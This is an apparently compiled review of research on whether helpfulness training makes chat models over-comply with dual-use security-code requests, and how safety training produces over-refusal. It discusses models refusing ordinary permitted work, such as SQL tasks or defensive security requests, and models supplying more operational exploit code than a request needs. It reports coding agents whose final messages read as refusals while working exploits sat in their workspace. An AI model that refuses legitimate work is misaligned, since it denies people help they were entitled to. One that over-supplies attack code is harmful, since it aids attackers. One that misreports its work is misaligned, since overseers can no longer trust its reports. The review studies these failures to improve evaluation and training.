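# Helpfulness Training and Over-Compliance in Code Generation: Evidence and the Trade-off with Refusal

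## What the question means and how it is measured

Some of the code that people ask chat models to write can be used for both attack and defence. Security staff and intruders both need vulnerability scanners, monitoring tools and demonstrations that a software flaw is real. Companies train chat models to help users and also to refuse some requests, and these aims conflict when users ask for this kind of code. Researchers ask whether training for helpfulness leads models to supply such code too readily, whether this changes when a user claims to be a security professional, and what honest users lose when models refuse more often.

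### Four requests about one codebase

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, give four requests about the same private codebase. The mildest asks the model to check the code for syntax errors and unused imports. The second asks for a check against the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of the most serious web application security risks. The third also asks the model to write an exploit for anything it finds, meaning code that uses a flaw to achieve an attacker's goal, such as unauthorised access. The fourth adds finding targets with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and running the exploits against them. Linder and colleagues rank the four by how much of an attack the model would carry out if it complied, which is one of five dimensions in their framework for deciding what to refuse.

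The requests at either end are easy to judge. An attacker has no use for a list of unused imports, and it is hard to think of an honest reason for breaking into strangers' machines picked from a search engine. The vulnerability check is harder to judge because the code's owner and someone who stole it would want the same list. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) similarly notes that the answer to a plain request to find vulnerabilities in one's own code could lead to a patch or a break-in. Calling the code "private" or "mine" does not prove ownership, since a thief could do the same. The request for exploits looks worse, but penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, write exploits as part of their job.

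Both middle requests are plausibly legitimate. Honest users often make them, but they would also help an attacker, and nothing in them shows which kind of user is asking. Code that is useful to both kinds of user is dual-use. Linder and colleagues conclude that a request by itself does not reliably reveal intent. They also distrust any stated purpose, because a malicious user can lie, and recommend that developers judge the technical content instead. They acknowledge that an attacker can get around this by splitting the work into small requests, each of which contributes little on its own.

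A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that a flaw is real and reachable, and it is the step between finding the flaw and exploiting it. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these steps with an old flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites. An analysis explains that poor error handling can let PHP write outside its allotted memory. A proof of concept makes PHP crash under a memory-checking tool, which proves the bug exists but gives an attacker little beyond that. The public exploit opens a remote shell, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's server.

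The PHP case is clear-cut, but some flaws let an outsider run commands on a server directly, and even the smallest demonstration of such a flaw becomes an attack if the command is changed. Saebo and colleagues note that public code collections also use the labels "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently. They asked three security experts to rate 430 proof-of-concept tasks on a four-level scale, according to how much work would remain before an attacker had something usable. Pairs of experts chose the same level 52.5% of the time. Their ratings fell on the same side of the researchers' line between safe and risky 82.4% of the time, so in nearly one comparison in five they disagreed about whether a model should help at all. This disagreement affects any test that uses a single line to score models on such tasks.

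### Two errors, and a different problem

Over-compliance takes two forms. A model may answer when it should have refused, as it would by carrying out the search-and-attack request. It may also be right to help but supply more operational code than the purpose requires. For example, a maintainer who wants to confirm that a reported flaw is reachable needs only a crash, so a model that returns a working remote shell has over-complied even though the request was legitimate.

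Detecting when a model adds harmful material nobody asked for is much harder than detecting when it answers a request it should have refused, because many tests record only whether the model complied. Saebo and colleagues, for instance, rate the danger of each task, not of the model's response, and they acknowledge that responses to the same task can differ substantially in how dangerous they are. Such a design will catch a model that writes exploits on demand but mostly miss one that adds attack features to a harmless demonstration.

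Over-refusal is the refusal of a request that the model should have met. For example, if a model refuses to check code for vulnerabilities, a flaw may stay in the code. Developers count this as a failure. OpenAI admits that restrictions meant to prevent harm have made good-faith security work harder, and Anthropic rejects "refuse-if-in-doubt" help in *Claude's Constitution*, a document it uses to train its Claude models.

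Over-compliance and over-refusal need to be measured together, because a model can avoid the first by refusing everything and the second by answering everything. The same model can also make both errors, for example by refusing the vulnerability check and then writing the exploit for a user who words the request differently. Whether a model should comply always depends on someone's policy. Linder and colleagues leave the policy to each organisation's tolerance for risk, while Saebo and colleagues report results for several thresholds, so the same answer can count as correct under one threshold and as over-compliance under a stricter one.

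Separate research tests whether models accidentally write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, such as a login page that an attacker can get past. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, review thirteen public sets of malicious-code requests and criticize the literature for routinely confusing this subject with refusal. The confusion is understandable, since both are called "code security" and the first release of CyberSecEval, a test suite from Meta, measured both. Refusal tests request malicious software and score whether the model declines, while tests for accidental insecurity make an innocent request and check the resulting code for bugs. A model could do well on either test while failing the other, and only the refusal results bear on over-compliance.

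Young and Moody also distinguish requests for an explanation, such as how a keylogger (a program that records what someone types) works, from requests for code, such as a working keylogger. Models treat the two differently, so a refusal rate from a test set that mixes them combines two behaviours in one number.

### How a chat model is made

Most companies keep their training recipes private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published its recipe in full. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage.

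1. **Pretraining.** The model learns to predict the next piece of text across up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A shorter round follows on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as code and mathematics. The result can continue a document but has had little training in answering a user.
2. **Instruction tuning.** The model learns to imitate example answers to requests. Engineers call this supervised fine-tuning.
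3. **Preference training.** The model sees pairs of answers to one request, a better and a worse, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. Olmo 3 learns from the pairs directly. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model on people's comparisons and then train the chat model to earn high scores from it.
4. **Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.** The model earns a reward when, say, its mathematical answer is correct or its program passes the tests.

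The Olmo developers mixed safety training into the other training stages rather than giving it a separate one. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the list of data for the chat version of Olmo 3, with about 2.1 million examples for instruction tuning and 150,000 pairs for preference training. One safety collection, CoCoNot, which covers requests that a model should not simply fulfil, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs. WildChat, a single source of ordinary chat, supplies 302,406 examples. So the same network learns to answer and to decline in the same stages, with far more data for answering. Developers who leave out the refusal data get a helpful-only model, which researchers can use for comparison.

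Training recipes differ between companies. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* describes training on documents written in line with the company's constitution, chats that show good responses to difficult questions, and a varied set of environments. It reports that at the time of Claude 4, the great majority of this training was ordinary chat with human feedback.

### Where a refusal comes from

Training is only one source of refusals. Many providers also run a filter, a separate classifier that blocks or reroutes a request regardless of what the model would have done. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a proof of concept, including an exploit, for a published flaw in a web framework. On the default service, the filter may stop the conversation with a notice about cybersecurity risk. If the request gets through,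 the model may decline to write the exploit and instead offer a version scanner and rules for spotting attacks in logs. OpenAI calls this a safe completion, an answer that gives as much help as the policy allows. A user whose defensive work OpenAI has vetted receives the working proof of concept.

Either a provider's filter or the model itself can refuse a request for an exploit, but only the model's own response is evidence about its training. Saebo and colleagues logged 5,614 refusals from seven models that the public can reach only through their makers' services. Of these, 5,586 (99.5%) came from provider filters or from fallbacks, in which the provider hands the request to another model. A high refusal rate for such a product may therefore be almost no evidence of how its model would behave without the filter.

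### How researchers count refusals

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists the usual automatic methods: a search for stock phrases, a small classifier built to detect refusals, and a general chat model used as a judge. Human labels are the standard for checking all three. The methods agree fairly well on outright refusals and full answers but disagree on partial answers, which are common when the request is dual-use.

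Phrase searches are easy to run and repeat, but they wrongly count an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of bias and not of code, read all 67 responses that its search had flagged and confirmed 63 as refusals. The other four were substantive answers that contained the phrase. Reading only the flagged responses cannot show how many refusals the search missed, and a search will miss any refusal in unusual words. For example, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) tested a model without instruction tuning, which has not picked up the stock phrases. A phrase search found refusals to 0.4% of prompts, while a safety classifier found 3.2%. On the tuned models, the classifier usually reported less over-refusal than the phrase search.

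Judging models and trained classifiers match human judgments more closely than phrase searches do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods on responses to XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting exaggerated caution. The WildGuard classifier matched the human consensus on 96.3% of responses, and a phrase search matched it on 90.0%. Human labellers agreed with one another on 89.7% to 95.3% of responses, which leaves little room for improvement. Most of the remaining disagreements involved partial help, such as a reply that states a limitation and then offers something useful. WildGuard classified these replies as refusals, while the human labellers were split.

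Researchers can settle such cases with written rules. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gave its judging model criteria under which a vague deflection counts as a refusal, as does an on-topic answer without the actionable details. A reply that only asks the user to clarify a harmless request counts as ambiguous. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) points out that a judging model may itself refuse to look at the material. That study used a phrase search and then had people review the results.

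The rule for classifying replies as refusals affects both error rates. For example, OpenAI's safe completion declines to provide the exploit and offers a scanner. A phrase search would probably score this as a refusal because of how the reply opens, and the written criteria point the same way. That score makes the model look safe in a test of requests that deserve refusal, but it adds to the model's over-refusal in a test of honest requests, even if the scanner was all the user needed. The opposite mistake also occurs when a reply apologises and then supplies the whole program, but a phrase search scores it as a refusal.

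Compliance is harder to measure in code than in ordinary chat because someone has to decide whether the program would do harm. Young and Moody describe a judge built for MalwareBench, one of their thirteen sets, that grades both whether the model refused and how fully its response implements the malicious program. GPT-4o, used as the judge, agreed with expert labels about 80% of the time, and two other models agreed 67% and 69% of the time. Coding agents work through many steps and save files as they go, so their final message can be completely misleading. Saebo and colleagues found 12 cases that their method had scored as refusals although the agent had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace. Some test designers therefore run the code. JAWS-Bench, another of the thirteen sets, checks in turn whether the agent complied, whether the attack succeeded, whether the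 code is valid and whether it runs.

Human labels are a weaker standard for code than the XSTest figures suggest. None of the thirteen sets reports a standard statistic for how well independent raters agreed on what counted as a refusal. The sets also differ in their requests and in who or what scores the responses, so Young and Moody decline to pool the refusal rates. If a model refuses 60% of one set and 30% of another, the difference may come from the sets or the scoring rather than from the model's behavior.

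## What training theory predicts

Preference training can be written as a short formula, which shows where pressure towards over-compliance comes from and how safety training can produce over-refusal.

### How a helpfulness score counts against refusing

Reinforcement learning from human feedback begins with a model that can already answer requests, written π₀. Training looks for a new model π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

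$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here x is a request, y is the model's answer and r(x,y) is the reward model's score for that answer. The first term is the average score over the training requests. The second term penalizes drift, using the KL divergence to measure how far the new model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a larger β keeps the model near its starting point, while a smaller β lets it move further to increase its reward. Developers want to limit drift because the reward model is imperfect, and a chat model that drifts far enough can get high scores for nonsense.

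The penalty for drifting from the starting model can be very weak. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set β to 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points. With so small a penalty, the outcome of training depends almost entirely on the reward model.

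Developers fit the reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 2.2 predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 90% of the time.

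Suppose a user asks for a vulnerability scanner, and one answer supplies a working scanner while the other declines. If raters told to pick the more helpful answer choose the scanner nine times out of ten, the fitted reward model scores it 2.2 points above the refusal. Training then makes the model more likely to supply the scanner. If these are the only two possible answers, the optimal model's odds of answering equal the starting odds multiplied by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in score. A model that began by refusing half the time would refuse 10% of the time with β at 1, and 1.2% with β at 0.5. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, but it pushes in the same direction. Olmo 3's method has no reward model but learns the same preference from the pairs.

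None of these steps depends on the request being innocent. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) give the example of two answers to someone who asks how to become a serial killer. The fuller answer is rated more helpful but less harmless than the refusal. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data did far worse than chance at identifying the less harmful of two answers.

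Raters can use their own judgment about what counts as helpful, and many would mark down an answer that helps with an obvious crime. This check is weakest for plausibly legitimate requests, because they look like ordinary work. The argument also gives little basis for estimating the size of the effect in code. Bai and colleagues collected hardly any conversations about programming, so their reward model would have had to extrapolate from ordinary chat to a request for an exploit.

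### Why the ratings carry no information about intent

A reward model receives the request and the answer. If an administrator and an intruder type the same words, it must give the same answer the same score. A chat model that helps the administrator and refuses the intruder therefore scores no higher than one that does the reverse. Training cannot reward correct guesses about intent unless something in the text reveals it. At best, the chat model can learn how to treat the average sender of a given request.

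Ratings often do not measure even that average. Bai and colleagues collected their data in two separate exercises. In one, workers asked for help with everyday tasks and picked the more helpful answer. In the other, workers tried to draw out harmful behavior and picked the more harmful answer, which developers then treated as the worse one. The workers knew their own intent because the assignment set it. Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on both sets may first classify a conversation by which set it resembles and then score the answer accordingly. A request for a vulnerability scanner resembles both sets, so the answer's score may depend on surface features such as the request's wording.

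More recent methods can have the same gap. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, reward safe answers on harmful prompts and helpful answers on a separate set of harmless ones. They recognise that many prompts have both a harmful and a benign reading, and they train the model to consider the harmful reading before it answers. This might help a model notice a legitimate use that it would otherwise miss, but the model still cannot know whether the person who typed the request has a harmful or a benign purpose.

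### How safety training pulls the other way

Developers can add comparisons in which the less harmful answer is preferred. This reverses the pressure, but it can go too far because refusing is an easy way to score well. Bai and colleagues note that a reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. To refuse, the model only has to recognise the type of request, whereas a helpful answer requires it to do the task. Earlier in their project, many of their models gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They partly corrected this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

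The data collection method made the problem worse. Because workers in the second exercise always picked the more harmful answer, the model learned what to avoid but saw few examples of a good reply to a difficult request. Training of this kind does little to steer a model toward safe completions.

Combining two scores also forces developers to decide how much harmlessness is worth in terms of helpfulness. The simplest method subtracts a fixed multiple of a harm score from the helpfulness score. Dai and colleagues instead proposed a limit on harm. They fit a reward model to helpfulness ratings and a separate cost model to harmfulness ratings, and then solve a constrained problem. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes it as follows, apart from the drift penalty:

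$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

The cost c is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones, and τ is the limit on its average. To solve the problem, developers fold the limit into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - \tau\big)$$

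The multiplier λ sets how heavily training weighs harm (cost) against helpfulness (reward). Suppose that an exploit scores 3 points more than a refusal on reward and 1.5 points more on cost. Training then favours supplying the exploit when λ is below 2 and refusing when λ is above 2. Developers set a limit on average cost, and training adjusts λ to meet it. Dai and colleagues keep a running average of the cost of the model's answers. When the average exceeds the limit, λ rises and the next updates penalise harm more heavily. When the average is below the limit, λ falls, which is meant to stop the model from sacrificing helpfulness for unneeded safety. They report a better balance than with any of seven fixed weights, although *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues for returning to a fixed penalty.

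The limit applies to average harm, so many harmless answers can offset a dangerous piece of code. Dai and colleagues first state the limit for every answer to every request, then relax it because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that much. Suppose 99 harmless answers have a harm score of −1 each and one dangerous exploit has a score of 50. The average is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero, so the penalty for harm falls. The average also depends on the mix of training requests. If developers add many hostile requests, the average harm score rises and so does the penalty on every risky answer, including those to honest users, at least until the model learns to refuse the new requests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the finished model is to meet even the average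 limit.

### When complying would be right

A developer who knew the consequences of each answer could skip the ratings and work out a rule directly. Imagine that a service receives many copies of the same request, and that a fraction p of them come from malicious users. Complying gives each honest user a benefit B and lets each malicious user do added harm H, both compared with refusing. The average value of complying is then

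$$(1-p)B - pH$$

which is positive when

$$p < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

Linder and colleagues weigh similar quantities in their framework. They estimate how much an answer raises the chance of a successful attack and how much damage the attack would do, and weigh this against the defensive benefit and how often legitimate users make the request. They put the estimates into decision trees rather than a formula.

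With illustrative values of B = 1 and H = 500, the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2%, so the developer should comply only if fewer than about one sender in 500 is malicious. If nine tenths of the harm would have happened anyway because attackers could easily get the code elsewhere, H falls to 50 and the threshold rises to 1.96%. This is a strong argument for complying, but it applies to honest users too. If nine tenths of their benefit is also available elsewhere, B falls to 0.1 and the threshold returns to about 0.2%. The threshold therefore depends on how much attackers rely on the model compared with honest users.

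The same arithmetic shows when a model should help but provides too much. Suppose a maintainer wants to check whether a flaw is reachable. A full exploit has benefit B = 1 and harm H = 50, while a demonstration that only crashes the program has B = 0.9 and H = 2. If 1% of senders are malicious, the exploit passes the test because 1% is below the 1.96% threshold. But its average value is 0.49, compared with 0.87 for the crash demonstration. A developer who considers only full compliance and refusal would therefore choose the exploit, even though the crash demonstration is better. The extra operational code adds 0.1 of benefit and 48 of harm, so it is worth providing only if fewer than about 0.2% of senders are malicious.

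Constrained training would reproduce the threshold if complying instead of refusing raised the reward score by (1−p)B and the cost score by pH. The model should then comply when p is below B/(B+λH), where the multiplier λ scales the harm. With H at 50, a λ of 10 brings the threshold back to 0.2%.

However, the ratings match these quantities poorly. Dai and colleagues had raters mark an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. That label records whether harm is possible, not how likely it is or whether it would have happened anyway. None of the categories names malicious software. The closest is probably privacy violation, which includes unauthorised access to personal data.

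### What a stated profession should change

Users can add information by saying who they are. Suppose that a share a of malicious users and a share h of honest users claim to work in security. By Bayes' rule, the chance that someone who makes the claim is malicious is

$$p' = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)h}$$

If the initial chance of malice is 1%, and 60% of attackers and 30% of honest users make the claim, then hearing it raises the chance to 0.006/0.303, or 1.98%. If the shares are reversed, the chance falls to 0.5%. The same claim can therefore be evidence for or against the user, depending on which group makes it more often.

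| Attackers who make the claim | Honest users who make the claim | Chance of malice after the claim | Decision at a 1.96% threshold | Decision at a 0.2% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 1.98% | Refuse (narrowly) | Refuse |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00% | Comply | Refuse |
| 30% | 60% | 0.50% | Comply | Refuse |
| 100% | 60% | 1.66% | Comply | Refuse |

A user's explanation could make malicious intent more or less likely. Attackers who expect a refusal have a reason to offer a cover story, while a professional doing routine work may see no need to explain. But many honest users who need this kind of code do work in security and may mention it in passing. Even a claim that is more common among honest users often should not change the decision. At the 0.2% threshold, honest users would have to make it just over five times as often as attackers before the model should comply.

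An unverified claim also becomes weaker evidence once attackers learn that it works. The last row of the table shows the favourable case with attackers making the claim every time. The chance of malice rises from 0.5% to 1.66%, so the claim counts slightly against the user. Checking identities avoids this problem because attackers cannot pass a check just by typing a sentence. If 60% of honest users and only 1% of attackers could pass, the chance of malice among those who passed would be about 0.02%.

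Preference training does not specifically reward this reasoning. Raters judging helpfulness may believe a user's stated job and prefer the answer that suits it, regardless of what share of attackers make the same claim. The reward model would then learn that such a claim always favours compliance.

### Is the training method to blame?

Lambert disputes that preference training itself makes models refuse too much or too little. He calls it "inaccurate" to blame the training methods for over-refusals seen in 2023, such as Claude 2.1 declining to explain how to stop all the Python processes on a server, apparently because the user had written "kill". In his view, the methods and the developer's guidelines for choosing data together set the balance between safety and other abilities. He thinks deployment settings also contributed to these examples, including the system prompt, the standing instructions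 a model receives before a conversation. He recommends changing the training data to fix the problem.

Lambert's argument about refusing too often applies equally to complying too often. The RLHF objective has no term for compliance. Training reinforces whatever the reward model scores highly, and those scores depend on the comparisons developers collect and the instructions they give raters. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, describes a process that produces a helpful-only model when given only helpfulness data. The same process produces a significantly more harmless model when given both helpfulness and harmlessness data. It is therefore more defensible to say that training on helpfulness ratings leads to over-compliance when too little in the data favours refusal than to blame RLHF in general.

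The training method would still matter even with better guidelines. Comparisons of text cannot record intent that the text does not reveal, and a limit on average harm can permit rare but serious harm. Lambert calls over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" in this kind of training, because the reward model only approximates what developers want. A slight bias in the ratings could therefore become much stronger in the finished model. To separate the effects of the data and the method, researchers need to vary each while keeping the other fixed.

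### What the formulas leave open

The compliance threshold is only as reliable as its inputs, which must be estimated from little evidence. Request logs do not record whether a sender was malicious. Linder and colleagues had experts label how often legitimate users make a request, but they call these labels "highly subjective" and recommend using collected data instead. They do not include the frequency of malicious use, which p also requires, but mention it as a possible future addition.

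Added harm is even harder to estimate because a few attacks cause most of the damage. If one malicious user in a thousand does 500,000 units of harm and the others do none, the average is 500. Researchers who studied 300 such users would probably find no harm and conclude that the code was safe to supply. The benefit is spread over many defenders, who may each save an hour or fix a flaw that nobody would have exploited. People who agree on the formula can therefore reach opposite decisions about the same request, and the thresholds of Saebo and colleagues accordingly range from refusing every proof of concept to refusing none.

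The formulas also don't show what a trained model has learned. A model might refuse because it recognises danger in the code or because the request contains certain words. Both rules would earn similar rewards if dangerous requests in the training data usually contained those words, but they would lead to different responses to a defender who needs to discuss an exploit. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that refusals in its data were associated with security vocabulary, although every request came from a defensive competition. A model's written reasoning may not show which rule it uses either, since Kim and Kumar found that such reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model would have reached anyway.

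## Experiments that change the training

The most direct test of whether helpfulness training causes over-compliance would be to train the same model twice, with more helpfulness data in one run, and compare how often the two versions supply dual-use code. No one appears to have published such an experiment. Researchers have instead varied the safety training, the harmless data used alongside it, or the fine-tuning that customers do later. They have mostly tested the resulting models on ordinary text or openly malicious requests, so the effects may not carry over to requests for code that could plausibly be legitimate.

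### Early results on ordinary text

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback to turn GPT-3, a text predictor, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. During training, OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above harmlessness. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt asked for toxic text.

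This fits the theory, since the ratings rewarded doing what the user asked. But competence may explain part of the difference. GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions of any kind, so it may have written less toxic text because it misunderstood the request. Similarly, in tests on code, a model trained to be helpful may write more exploits because it has become more willing or a better programmer.

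Bai and colleagues at Anthropic directly studied the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Their first dataset had about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds added about 74,000 for helpfulness and only 2,000 for harmlessness, which brought the overall ratio to nearly three to one. Larger reward models learned both kinds of preference better and were less sensitive to the mixture. Many newer experiments use small models, so they may exaggerate a conflict that a larger model could partly resolve.

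### Rewarding the most useful safe answer

OpenAI used to train its models to judge each request and then either comply fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* how this can fail. They gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition. It answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded more threatening.

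Safe-completion training grades the answer instead. For each safety-related request, one reward model scores how well the answer follows OpenAI's content policy (s) and another scores how helpful it is (h). Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the final reward is their product:

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

An answer can score high on helpfulness by doing the task or, if the policy forbids that, by explaining the refusal and suggesting alternatives.

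Suppose a user asks for a proof of concept and the policy forbids a working exploit. The exploit might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for the same reward. A version scanner with rules for spotting attacks might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6, so training would favour it over both. If the reward depended only on refusing correctly, the bare refusal would get full marks and training would not push the model to offer the scanner.

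The product applies to each answer separately, so harmless answers cannot offset a dangerous one, whereas Dai and colleagues' limit on average harm allows this. But a mildly unsafe answer can still earn a higher reward than a safe one. If the safety model scored the exploit as a borderline case, at 0.7, the exploit's reward would be 0.7, compared with 0.6 for the scanner. The amount of operational detail the chat model learns to include therefore depends on how heavily the safety model penalizes it.

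To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a setup like the one used for o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model. One received refusal training and the other safe-completion training, while the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the data stayed the same. They ran both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers per prompt. A reasoning model classified the intent behind each prompt as benign, malicious or unclear ("dual-use").

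On dual-use prompts, the safe-completion model gave safe answers more often. The two models were about equally safe on benign and malicious prompts overall, but the safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit wrongdoing, the category that includes cybersecurity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor. In their comparison of two released models, GPT-5's reasoning version was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Those models differ in design, data and general ability, so the gap cannot be attributed to safe completions alone.

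Helpfulness rose for all three kinds of intent. Graders scored only the safe answers, on a scale from 1 to 4, where a bare refusal got 1 and general safety education got 2. The largest gain in the controlled comparison, more than one point, was on malicious prompts, but it could largely come from the model explaining its refusals and suggesting alternatives. The gains on benign and dual-use prompts, which matter more to honest users, were small but significant. The average helpfulness score also doesn't show how many honest requests the model refused.

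The severity results are more relevant to surplus operational detail. Another automatic grader, which did not see OpenAI's policy, rated the harmfulness of the unsafe answers and found the safe-completion model's failures milder for every kind of intent. The clearest published figures are for 620 prompts related to biological risk, where 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages cover only unsafe answers, so the difference in severity is separate from any change in how often the models failed.

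The automatic safety grades followed the company's own policy, so ratings from human reviewers who had not seen that policy are a useful check. The reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other answer more helpful in 30%. The share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

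This is the strongest controlled evidence on a large commercial model, and it suggests that developers can reduce both errors at once by changing what safety training rewards. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of helpfulness training, because both models received it. Yuan and colleagues also don't report separate results for code. Partial answers may work less well in code than in prose, since a general description of a vulnerability is often useful but half a program may not run.

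### Why refusal training spills over into harmless work

Safety training usually pairs harmful requests with refusals, and those requests contain plenty of harmless wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that models learn to refuse the harmless wording too, and calls these cues "refusal triggers".

To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters refused 3.6% of these cleaned requests before safety training. After safety training that gave refusals a weight of 0.2 and helpful answers a weight of 0.8, it refused 71.4% of them, but only 45.4% of versions that GPT-4o had reworded until they barely resembled the originals. So the model was more likely to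 refuse a harmless request if it looked like a harmful one from its training.

Developers normally try to prevent over-refusal by adding ordinary instructions with helpful answers to the training data. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 such examples from Alpaca, a general instruction set, with 248 harmless examples built from the refusal triggers. They started from an "uncensored" Llama 3, which rarely refuses, and trained it either by imitation or by reinforcement learning.

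| Training of the Llama 3 model | Ordinary SQL tasks refused | Harmless but suspicious-looking prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Imitation, with Alpaca | 99.1% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Imitation, with matched examples | 5.4% | 59.2% | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, with Alpaca | 2.1% | 98.5% | 8.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, with matched examples | 1.3% | 57.1% | 25.3% |

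SQL tasks can contain words such as "drop", "inject" and "execute", which can look dangerous outside a technical setting. The imitation-trained model refused nearly all the SQL tasks when Alpaca was the harmless data. The matched examples almost eliminated these refusals. SQL refusals stayed low under reinforcement learning even with Alpaca, so the training method mattered as well as the data.

The models improved with the matched examples, but they also answered more harmful prompts and still refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked suspicious. Xue and colleagues claim that their method brings refusals below the starting level, but in the main imitation experiments refusals stayed at or above that level on every benchmark.

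The two harmless datasets also differ in size and style, so similarity to the harmful requests may not explain the whole gap. In a comparison that isolates similarity better, Xue and colleagues replaced the matched examples with more loosely related versions. Answers to harmful prompts fell from 8.0% to 3.5%, but refusals of ordinary chat requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6%.

These experiments used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and detected refusals by searching for phrases, which can miss partial or unusual refusals. The SQL tasks were ordinary database work, not security work. Still, the mechanism could be especially damaging for dual-use code, because a penetration tester's request may share almost all its wording with an attacker's, and matched examples might teach the model to answer both.

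NVIDIA included both harmful answers and over-refusals among the rejected answers in the preference data for Nemotron 3 Nano, an open model. A reward model trained on such pairs can learn to score refusals highly for harmful requests and poorly for harmless ones, so that refusing everything that looks risky no longer scores well. The training recipe alone doesn't show how much this data changed the finished model.

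Kim and Kumar changed the reward instead of the harmless data. They rewarded harmful reasoning, up to a cap, so that their 1.5-billion-parameter model would consider the harmful reading of a harmful prompt, and they separately rewarded a safe final answer. Their first version added these two rewards together and applied the total to the whole response. The answers soon became safe, but the reasoning kept becoming more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. Training was more stable when they applied the first reward only to the reasoning and the second only to the final answer.

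The final model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and compliance, compared with 0.892 for a version that received only the usual reward for its final answer. Kim and Kumar calculate this measure as a quadratic mean:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{safety}^2 + \text{compliance}^2}{2}}$$

A model that refused everything would score 1 on safety and 0 on compliance, but still get a combined score of 0.707. The combined score therefore penalizes over-refusal only lightly, and a gain of 0.038 could come from either safety or compliance. The experiment is better evidence that rewards for harmful prompts can change behavior on harmless ones. Because the safety score came from a general content-moderation classifier, there is little reason to assume that the result would hold for exploits.

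### Retraining a model on code

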